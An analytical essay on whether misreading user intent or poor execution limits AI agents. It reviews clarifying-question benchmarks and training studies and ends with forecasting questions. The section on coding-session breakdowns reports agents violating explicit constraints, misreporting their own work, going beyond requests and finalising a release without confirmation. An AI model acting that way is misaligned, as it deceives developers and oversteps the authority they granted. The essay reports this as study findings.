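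If nobody in the training environment can answer, asking a question earns 0, so guessing is the better policy whenever it has any chance of being right. Penalizing wrong answers would change that. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and stopping to ask earns 0. A guess with probability *g* of being right then earns *g* − 3(1 − *g*) points on average, so guessing is better than asking only when *g* is above 75%.

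Pass-or-fail grades also penalize every mistake equally. In the rule that an agent should ask when *p* × *L* > *c*, this makes the loss *L* the same for deleting a database as for misnaming a file. This may be one reason the stakes hardly affected how often agents acted in the study by Ji and colleagues.

Telling a model to ask questions doesn't reliably fix the problem. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gave models planning problems in which a simulated person had stated only some of their goals and was wrong about the starting situation. The models saw the person's intended plan and had to name all the goals. None of them asked questions unprompted, though the instructions only told them to name the goals.

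The researchers then had the models write questions and gave them a simulated person's answers. On block-stacking problems, the share that Gemma-4-26B got completely right rose from 13% to 42%. On problems about planetary rovers, Qwen3.5-27B's share fell from 52% to 37%. More than a third of Qwen's answers also included goals that the person didn't have, up from 11%. The model simulating the person caused part of the problem by sometimes giving misleading answers.

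### Rewarding useful questions

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 120 of their programming tasks with blockers and tested it on 30 others, once for database tasks and once for software tasks. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it earned a reward equal to the share of blockers it had uncovered, but nothing for completing the task.

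According to Scale AI, Ask-F1, which combines the precision and recall of the model's questions, rose by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Pass rates also rose, although they weren't part of the reward, which suggests that the model had been failing some tasks because it asked poor questions. The paper shows the pass rates only in a chart. With 30 test tasks, a pass rate of 30% has a standard error of about 8 points.

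A model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. But every training task had several blockers, so the model may have partly learned to assume that something is always missing. Its precision improved along with its recall, so it wasn't just asking more often. Giving the trained model complete requests and counting its questions would show how well it had learned when not to ask.

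Dai and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3.5-9B on their shopping test, one by imitating 500 selected conversations and the other by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a separate, fixed model read each conversation and then ranked the products, so the trained model could improve the ranking only by holding a more informative conversation.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results. In those columns, a model counts as confident when its uncertainty is below the median for all conversations.

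| Version | Right first choice | Confident and wrong | Unsure and wrong | Accuracy when confident | Accuracy when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.2% | 53.0% | 32.0% | 17% | 11% |
| Imitation | 19.6% | 30.9% | 49.5% | 23% | 18% |
| Reinforcement learning | 23.6% | 18.8% | 57.5% | 47% | 10% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confident choices were right far more often than its unsure ones, so confident errors didn't fall just because the model had become less confident about everything. Its confidence had become informative, and an agent could use it to decide when to ask another question.

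This model committed after about eight of a possible 15 turns on average, and in most conversations it was both unsure and wrong. The training reward may explain this. Dai and colleagues deduct a little for each turn when they evaluate a model, but in training they deducted nothing for turns and 0.5 for reaching the limit without committing. They also gave the model no reward for admitting that it still couldn't tell.

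The gain of 8.4 points is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, but other results make it less impressive. On the five products from the study with people, the trained model's first choice was right 27.5% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the untrained model and 48.0% for people. The evaluation scores also imply that training moved the right product from about 11th place to 8th on average, and a random ordering would put it 8th. An untrained 35-billion-parameter model from the same family had scored 54% on the shopping test with vague customers.

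Tack and colleagues trained for interpretation instead, using their arithmetic problems in which the aim changes. After fewer than 50 training steps, Qwen3-4B's score on these problems rose from 64% to 76%, while its score on fully stated problems rose from 94% to 95%. The gap between the two scores shrank from 30 points to 19.

That training brought a very small model level with Kimi K2.5, which scored 75.5%, and within five points of GPT 5.5. The larger models may therefore have had little training of this kind. But the same generator produced both the training conversations and the test, and it introduces many corrections with stock phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that". The small model may have learned to spot those phrases, so a user who changes the subject without saying so could still confuse it. Tack and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

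### Choosing what to ask

A model that is willing to ask still has to choose a good question. To study this choice, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed different kinds of information from bug reports in *Asking What Matters* and measured how often a coding agent still fixed the bug. Error messages and similar evidence of the failure seemed to matter most, though the confidence intervals for the different kinds of information overlapped.

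They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, CLARITI, to write questions for the user before the coding agent starts. Its reward had four equal parts:

- whether the questions avoided asking for information already in the report
- whether they were specific to this bug
- whether the complete report contained the answers
- how much that kind of information had mattered in the earlier measurements

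The training didn't reward successful fixes directly, because that would have required a full coding attempt for every set of questions. The table shows the results on 250 incomplete reports. The last column is the number of questions per extra bug fixed.

| Who wrote the questions | Bugs fixed | Questions per report | Questions per extra bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 72 |
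| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 39 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 21 |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI recovered 75% of the loss caused by missing information, compared with 69% for GPT-5. That difference amounts to three bugs and could easily be due to chance. CLARITI's clearer advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions.

When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for answerable questions, the share of bugs fixed fell to 24.4%. They argue that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. But GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable, and the agent fixed 29.6% of bugs with them, so something else must have contributed. Even after full training, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were about information missing from the short report but present in the complete one.

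CLARITI also struggled to spot gaps that take a deep understanding of the code to notice, and GPT-5 did better on those. Skill at asking therefore depends partly on capability, which training a small model to ask can't fully replace.

### Answering several readings at once

An assistant can sometimes avoid asking a clarifying question by answering every plausible reading of a request. If someone wants a list of horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, the budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained Qwen3-4B to list up to five readings with an answer for each. They rewarded the model for the share of valid answers it covered when a request was ambiguous, and for the share of its answers that were right when the request was clear, which discouraged it from inventing extra readings.

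The trained model covered every valid reading for 74.1% of ambiguous database questions, compared with 3.8% with prompting alone. On a second set of questions that it hadn't trained on, it scored 49.1%, compared with 9.3% with prompting. A version trained by imitation scored 58.8% on the first set but only 9.1% on the second, so it seems to have learned patterns specific to the first set. A prompted model with 235 billion parameters scored lower than the small trained model on both sets, at 18.3% and 38.2%.

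The trained model still treated some clear questions as ambiguous. On clear questions about a passage of text, only 41% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 71% for the version trained by imitation. Saparina and Lapata argue that extra readings are better than silently committing to the wrong one. That is reasonable when the user can compare two short lists, but an agent asked to delete a folder can't carry out both readings and then let the user choose. The number of readings also grows quickly. A job with five open decisions and two options for each has 32 readings.

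### What better asking costs

The training reward determines when it is worthwhile for a model to ask a question. In the scheme Trinh and colleagues used, a question that finds a new blocker on a task with four of them adds 0.3 to the reward immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a useless question subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a new blocker is above about 15%. A model could gain reward by asking even if five out of six of its questions were useless, a rate few people would tolerate from a colleague.

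How much of the user's time is worth spending on questions depends on the job. If each answer takes a minute, CLARITI's questions take about 21 minutes of the user's time for each extra bug fixed. That may be worthwhile for a serious bug but would be absurd for sorting a folder. Training doesn't have to make conversations longer, though. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, reinforcement learning cut the average conversation from 8.9 turns to 7.9.

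Pass rates don't measure how many of a model's questions are relevant. In the results Trinh and colleagues published, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27% of tasks and Opus 4.6 passed 24%, but 36% of Opus 4.7's questions were relevant, compared with 40% of Opus 4.6's. Scale Labs attributes the combination of a higher pass rate and a lower Ask-F1 to luck on a few tasks.

Models may also learn habits that suit only the simulated user. The simulator in HiL-Bench resolves at most one blocker per question, so a model learns to send several narrow questions where a person might prefer a single message covering everything. Dai and colleagues instruct their simulated customer to be brief and never volunteer details. A model trained on that customer could learn to keep questioning people who would have explained everything on their own. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator leaves out behaviour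 such as contradiction and frustration with the assistant.

Developers also have to decide how far a model should go beyond the user's literal words. Dai and colleagues instructed their assistants to always ask when a message is unclear, using a prompt adapted from the earlier CollabLLM project. OpenAI's *Model Spec* discourages trivial questions, and for the user clearing an inbox, it recommends archiving the promotions instead of deleting them. A grader that checked for literal deletion would penalise that reply, while one that rewarded finding hidden goals might encourage additions like the ones Qwen made in the planning problems. A model may therefore ask few questions because of its developer's policy rather than a lack of skill.

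### A cheap fix or easy early progress

These training runs took little compute. Dai and colleagues trained for about 90 steps on two GPUs, and Tack and colleagues used even fewer steps. Creating good training tasks can take more work. Each HiL-Bench task went through five or six rounds of human review, although Vijayvargiya and colleagues had a language model generate their training data.

Frontier models may be able to improve by similar amounts. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the share of HiL-Bench blockers that the model resolved by asking rose from 25% to 53%, while the share of its questions that were relevant stayed at 53%. Ask-F1 rose by 27 points on database tasks and 12 on software tasks, close to the gains from training Qwen3-32B. But the results don't show whether OpenAI trained for this or whether the improvement came with greater general capability.

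Overall, the gains look more like easy early progress than evidence that training can fix intent inference with little effort. The models were small and often performed poorly before training, when simple faults are easy to correct. The trained shopping assistant still chose the wrong product three times out of four, and it showed no clear gain on the products used to compare it with people. None of the experiments trained a frontier model or tested the result with real users, so none shows that the intent gap closes in frontier models.

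Training seems to teach models the habit of asking clarifying questions quickly, but knowing what to ask depends more on understanding the task. When a developer starts training for a test of clarifying questions, forecasters should therefore expect scores to improve more than results for real users, until someone has measured those results.

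## How to test which of the two limits results

Better intent inference would help users more than better execution only if models misread requests more often than they carry them out incorrectly. A short formula states this condition precisely and shows which number forecasters still need.

### A formula for success

Let *e* be the chance that a model completes a fully stated task. Let *q* be the share of requests that are underspecified, and *i* the chance that the model settles what the person wants in those cases, whether by interpretation or by asking. If settling the intent and doing the work are independent, overall success is

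(1 − *q*)*e* + *q* × *e* × *i*.

The share of all requests that the model misreads is *q*(1 − *i*). Perfect intent inference would raise *i* to 1 and overall success to *e*, a gain of

*q* × *e*(1 − *i*).

Perfect execution would raise *e* to 1, a gain of

(1 − *e*)(1 − *q*(1 − *i*)).

Most of the terms cancel when we subtract the gain from execution from the gain from intent inference, which leaves *q*(1 − *i*) − (1 − *e*). Intent inference is therefore the binding constraint when

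*q*(1 − *i*) > 1 − *e*,

or in words, when the model misreads more requests than it would botch if every request were complete. Dividing both sides by 1 − *i* gives a threshold for *q*: intent inference binds once the share of underspecified requests is above (1 − *e*)/(1 − *i*).

HiL-Bench gives values for *e* and *i*. Its programming tasks all lack details that an agent can get only by asking. Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.7% of the database tasks with full information and 39.3% when it had to ask, so *e* is 0.093 and *i* is 0.393/0.907, or about 0.43. The threshold is then 0.093/0.57, or about 16%.

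| Model and tasks | *e* | *i* | Intent binds when *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 0.907 | 0.43 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 0.691 | 0.14 | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 0.887 | 0.40 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 0.847 | 0.06 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 0.860 | 0.20 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 0.673 | 0.02 | 33% |

Opus 4.6 was much worse at working out intent on software tasks than on database tasks, yet its threshold for software is higher. It also failed far more of the software tasks than the database tasks when they were fully stated, so better execution would have helped more on software.

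### Binding without falling behind

If Opus 4.6's score on fully stated database tasks rose to 97% while *i* stayed at 0.43, the threshold would fall from 16% to about 5%. Intent inference would then limit results even if only one request in ten were incomplete.

In that example intent inference does not improve, but the threshold can fall even when intent inference improves as fast as capability. Capability's rise from 90.7% to 97% is a gain of 1.2 in log-odds. The same gain would raise *i* from 0.43 to 0.72, or 28 points compared with 6 for capability, and the threshold would still fall, to about 11%.

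This happens because the threshold is a ratio of two failure rates. In the example, execution failures fell by two-thirds, while failures to settle the intent fell by only half. The error rate is therefore the relevant scale for the constraint claim. A forecaster can reject the trend claim when it is measured in log-odds and still expect intent inference to become the binding constraint.

### When the assumptions fail

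Comparing the number of misread requests with the number of botched ones shows which problem limits results more, even if the two kinds of failure aren't independent. If the same requests tend to go wrong in both ways, fixing either problem alone helps fewer of them, but the overlap reduces both gains by the same amount. The estimate of *i* is affected, however, because dividing one pass rate by the other assumes independence. Depending on how the failures overlap, the threshold for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 15% to 18% on databases and from 34% to 52% on software.

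The formula also assumes that complete and incomplete requests are equally hard to carry out. If people leave more out when they request larger jobs, *e* will be lower for incomplete requests, and a forecaster should use the average failure rate over the real mix of jobs. Real gaps may also be easier or harder to fill than a benchmark's. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that omissions aren't random, because people often leave out what seems obvious to them. Some of that will also be obvious to a model, whereas nobody could guess the details missing from HiL-Bench. If *i* in ordinary database work were 0.8, the threshold would be 47% instead of 16%.

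The number of attempts matters for the same reason, and HiL-Bench allows three. If all the database tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, Opus 4.6 would succeed on a single attempt 55% of the time with full information and 15% of the time when it had to ask. The threshold would then be 63%. Because tasks differ in difficulty, the true threshold is probably lower, but anyone who gives an agent only one attempt shouldn't rely on the 16%.

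The assumption most likely to change the verdict is that all errors cost the same. If a misread request costs *L*<sub>m</sub> and a botched job costs *L*<sub>b</sub>, intent inference limits results when

*q*(1 − *i*) × *L*<sub>m</sub> > (1 − *e*) × *L*<sub>b</sub>.

An agent that reports an error wastes some time, but one that confidently finishes the wrong job may send an email or overwrite a file before anyone notices. If a misreading is five times as bad as a botched job, the 16% threshold falls to about 3%. An agent that stops to ask has neither misread the request nor botched the job, so the test should count only the interruption against it.

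Misreadings may not be the more damaging mistake, though. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 16,118 breakdowns that developers complained about in 20,574 coding sessions. About 8.5% of the breakdowns damaged code or another part of the system, compared with 25% of those that involved faulty code. Only 11 caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. A clearer request would not have helped much in those cases. The severity ratings are rough because the model that assigned them agreed with experts only 64% of the time.

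### Why benchmarks can't give the verdict

Trinh and colleagues' choice of tasks partly determines their conclusion that judgement is the binding constraint. They dropped tasks that models could pass without asking, which lowers *i*, and tasks that no model did well on with full information, which raises *e*. Both exclusions lower the threshold. Every task is also missing information, so *q* is 100%, and any threshold below 100% leads to the same conclusion.

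With different success rates, execution could be the limit instead. Suppose a model completes 70% of fully stated jobs and correctly infers the intent behind 80% of incomplete requests. Even if every request were incomplete, the model would misread only 20% of them, which is less than the 30% of jobs it fails when the intent is fully stated.

AM-Bench gives a different threshold. The agents' questions went unanswered, but Huang and colleagues estimated how often the agents would have succeeded with answers. Those estimates average about 34%, excluding the version that silently removes a ban, compared with 76.5% success on complete requests. That makes *i* about 0.44, almost the same as for Opus 4.6 on databases, but the threshold is 42% because the agents failed more of the complete requests.

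The harness and its instructions can change *i* without any change in the model. When Trinh and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding harnesses, GPT-5.5 passed 7% of them in Codex with the default settings and 53% after they rewrote the instructions to say that the agent must ask questions and would fail the task if it didn't. Questions per task rose from 0.5 to 4.7. If GPT-5.5 could pass 85% of these tasks with full information, which is only a guess, the new instructions would have raised the threshold from 16% to 40%.

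The same treatment raised Claude Opus 4.7's score in Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded better when the instructions stopped it from treating patterns in the code as answers. Some harnesses discourage or block questions once the agent starts writing code, so the software around the model accounts for part of the low starting scores.

For the newest models, *e* is missing. The HiL-Bench leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues maintain lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3% when it must ask, but gives no full-information score. If that score were 97%, the threshold would be 15%. If it were 90%, the threshold would be 71%, and below about 88%, intent inference wouldn't be the limit even on these tasks. The result for one of the best models available therefore depends on a difference of a few points in an unpublished score.

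Researchers studying other kinds of work have reached opposite conclusions. Zhou calls getting the relevant facts from people a major bottleneck for planning. For multi-turn question answering, *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) places the bottleneck after the clarification, when the model has to use what it has learned. Both could be right about their own tasks.

### How often real requests are incomplete

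There seems to be no published estimate of *q* for a random sample of real requests. Trinh and colleagues, in their work on coding harnesses, assert that almost all real engineering problems are underspecified, but give no figures. That is plausible if any omission counts as underspecification, since nobody writes down everything they want. But many omissions are harmless, which is why Pu and colleagues separate omissions that make agents fail from those that agents reliably fill in.

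The definition of a gap matters less when *q* and *i* both use it, because they change together. Suppose 20% of requests have a serious gap (*q*) and a model settles 40% of those (*i* = 0.4). It then misreads 12% of all requests. If we also count another 40% of requests whose gaps the model always fills correctly, *q* rises to 60% and *i* to 0.8, but the model still misreads 12%. A forecaster needs the share of requests misread, and *q* is useful mainly for calculating it. Combining *q* from one study with *i* from another that uses a different definition would give a meaningless result.

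*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct count. It collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a report with citations. The study examined 203 cases in which a researcher rewrote a research question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them (87%), the final version contained information missing from the first. The added information narrowed the scope in 45% of the 176 cases, introduced a technical term in 37%, and stated a preference about the answer in 33%.

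The 87% is far too high as an estimate of *q*, because people who got what they wanted had no reason to rewrite the question. If the researchers had rewritten one question in five, these cases would be only about 17% of all their questions. Some of the additions may also be preferences the researchers formed only after reading the first answer, so no agent could have inferred them beforehand.

Another approach is to skip *q* and count the failures directly. Tang and colleagues studied coding sessions from 1,639 public projects that took place between September 2024 and April 2026. A model found the breakdowns and gave each one or more labels.

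| What the agent did | All sessions | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or system | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
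| Ran a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

How strongly these results seem to support the constraint claim depends on which failures count as execution errors. Misread intent was more common than faulty code alone. Adding misdiagnoses and malformed commands puts execution errors ahead in editors (up to 38%, against 28% for misread intent), while misread intent stays slightly ahead on the command line (24%, against at most 22%).

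But a misreading is a failure of intent inference only if a complete request would have prevented it, and developers had left an important gap in just 44% of the misread cases. The cause labels fit this definition better. An underspecified instruction was a cause of 15% of breakdowns, while failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received was a cause of 36%. By that count, capability or willingness was the larger problem. The cause could not be determined in another 27%, which is enough to reverse the order if most of those were failures of intent inference.

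The trend in these logs mildly favours the view that execution is improving faster than intent inference. Breakdowns became less frequent per turn between February 2025 and April 2026. In editor sessions, faulty code made up a shrinking share of breakdowns, while the share of misreadings showed no clear trend. But violations of explicit constraints made up a growing share, and better intent inference wouldn't fix those. The models, users and jobs also changed over the period.

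These counts cover only failures that developers complained about, and many people don't complain. In *Invisible Failures in Human–AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 78% of AI failures in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. If users miss one kind of failure more often than the other, the less common kind could look more common. Suppose logs contain complaints about 100 misreadings and 120 execution failures, but users stay silent about 80% of misreadings and 60% of execution failures. The true totals would be 500 misreadings and 300 execution failures. Tang and colleagues suspect the opposite bias for minor bugs, which developers often fix in the editor without saying anything.

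Even for visible failures, the measured rate depends heavily on how they are counted. Tang and colleagues found about 0.05 breakdowns per turn in command-line sessions, whereas Baumann and colleagues, whose sessions are part of the same data, reported that users pushed back after 46% of prompts. One breakdown can prompt several complaints, and Tang and colleagues discarded nearly half of the candidates their software first flagged, due to weak evidence.

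### A study that could decide

The best way to settle the question would be to run a random sample of requests that people have sent to agents, each in three forms.

| Form | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| As asked | The original request, with the files and history that were available at the time |
| Questions allowed | The same, and the person who made the request answers questions |
| Fully stated | That person's complete description of what they wanted |

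Comparing the first two forms shows how much of the intent gap elicitation closes.

The researchers should draw the sample before anyone knows how the requests turned out, and should include abandoned sessions, because omitting them could greatly inflate the average success rating. Baumann and colleagues collected sessions with an average success rating of 73 out of 100. They calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing because users had given up, and those deserved a zero, the true average would be 59. Their collection is a good source of coding requests, but the study would also need office work, research and personal errands.

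The people who made the requests have to take part, and they should write the complete version before seeing any results. If they change their minds later, the researchers should record that separately instead of counting it as a misreading.

People also have to answer the agents' questions themselves in at least some of the runs. Zhou compared human operators with a simulated user and found that after a wrong plan, 43% of the operators' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of the simulated user's. A study with that simulator would therefore make asking look more effective than it is. Zhou used the human data, from 79 sessions with 19 people, to build a simulator that behaves more like the operators. A similar one could be used for some of the runs, since anyone who answers questions about the same request for five different models will get better at it.

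The complete version is hard to write. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2026) reports that models can infer unstated requirements 41.1% of the time, but that stating all of them doesn't consistently help. Models have trouble following many instructions at once, and requirements can conflict. An overlong description would therefore lower the fully stated score and make the intent gap look smaller than it is. The person should list only what would make them reject the result, and a skilled colleague could try a few tasks to check that the description is good enough.

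The person who made the request should judge the results without knowing which model or form produced them, and should judge separately whether the model attempted the right thing and whether it did it well. For coding, researchers could borrow the rules in *SWE-WhatIf*, which count a question that casts doubt on the agent's choice as pushback. They should also record when a user supplies information the agent could not have had, which those rules leave out.

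The limiting factor can then be found by comparing the remaining intent gap with the failure rate on fully stated requests. If the best model succeeds at 85% of fully stated requests and 60% of the originals with questions allowed, the gap is 25 points and the failure rate is 15%. Perfect execution could fix at most those 15%, so intent inference is the limiting factor, however the two kinds of failure overlap. About 300 requests would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result for a difference of this size. If the gap were smaller than the failure rate, identifying the limiting factor would also require the answers about whether the agent attempted the right thing.

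Testing the trend takes more data. METR compared automated test scores with maintainers' decisions and found a difference of 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. If the true difference is 9.6, a study that precise has about a 41% chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error must fall to about 3.4. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this would take about 760 patches instead of 296, or roughly two and a half times the data. To have the same chance of detecting a difference half as large, METR would have needed about ten times the original data.

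That calculation treats sampling as the only source of error. METR tested five models, and reviewing more patches from the same five wouldn't help if one of them was unusually good or bad for its date. A study of the trend should therefore include as many model generations as possible, all in the same harness, even if that means fewer requests per model.

### Questions to forecast

Each of these questions has a public source that could settle it, except the last, which depends on someone running the study.

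1. **Will any model reach 90% on the HiL-Bench leaderboard by 31 December 2027?** Scale Labs publishes the scores, and Muse Wonder led with 79.7% on 5 December 2026. A yes would favour the view that elicitation is catching up, although developers can train on tasks like these. A no would be weaker evidence that it has stalled, since faulty tasks might keep every model below 90%.

2. **Will Claude Fable 5.2's full-information score on the current version of HiL-Bench be at least 89%?** This resolves on the first score that Scale AI publishes by 30 June 2027, and is void if there is none. At 89% or more, the intent gap is larger than the failure rate on complete tasks, so intent inference still limits the model on this test. A score below 88% would mean that execution has become the limit even on tasks chosen to require questions, a serious blow to the constraint claim.

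3. **In command-line coding sessions from July to December 2027, will the share of breakdowns labelled as misread intent be more than 1.5 times the combined shares for faulty code, misdiagnoses and malformed commands?** The ratio was about 1.1 in the data that Tang and colleagues studied. The source would be the sessions that Baumann and colleagues have released by 31 March 2028, labelled with Tang and colleagues' categories. A yes would favour the view that execution is improving faster, and a ratio below 1 would favour the opposite view.

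4. **Will the first model to succeed at 90% of AM-Bench's complete requests also reach 60% on the versions with unclear goals or context?** The 60% refers to the estimate with answers that Huang and colleagues use, which averaged 33% across their models. Both scores should be averages over the original four harnesses. The source is the AM-Bench repository or a paper that applies the same formula by 31 December 2027, and the question is void if no model reaches 90%. A yes would suggest that intent inference is keeping up, and a no that it is falling behind.

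5. **Will a study of at least 300 randomly sampled real requests find that the intent gap, with questions allowed, is larger than the failure rate on fully stated requests?** The people who made the requests must judge the results, and the answer for the best model tested counts. This resolves on the first such study published by 31 December 2028. A yes would confirm the constraint claim for the kinds of work sampled. A no would favour execution as the limit, unless the judges' answers show that many requests failed in both ways.
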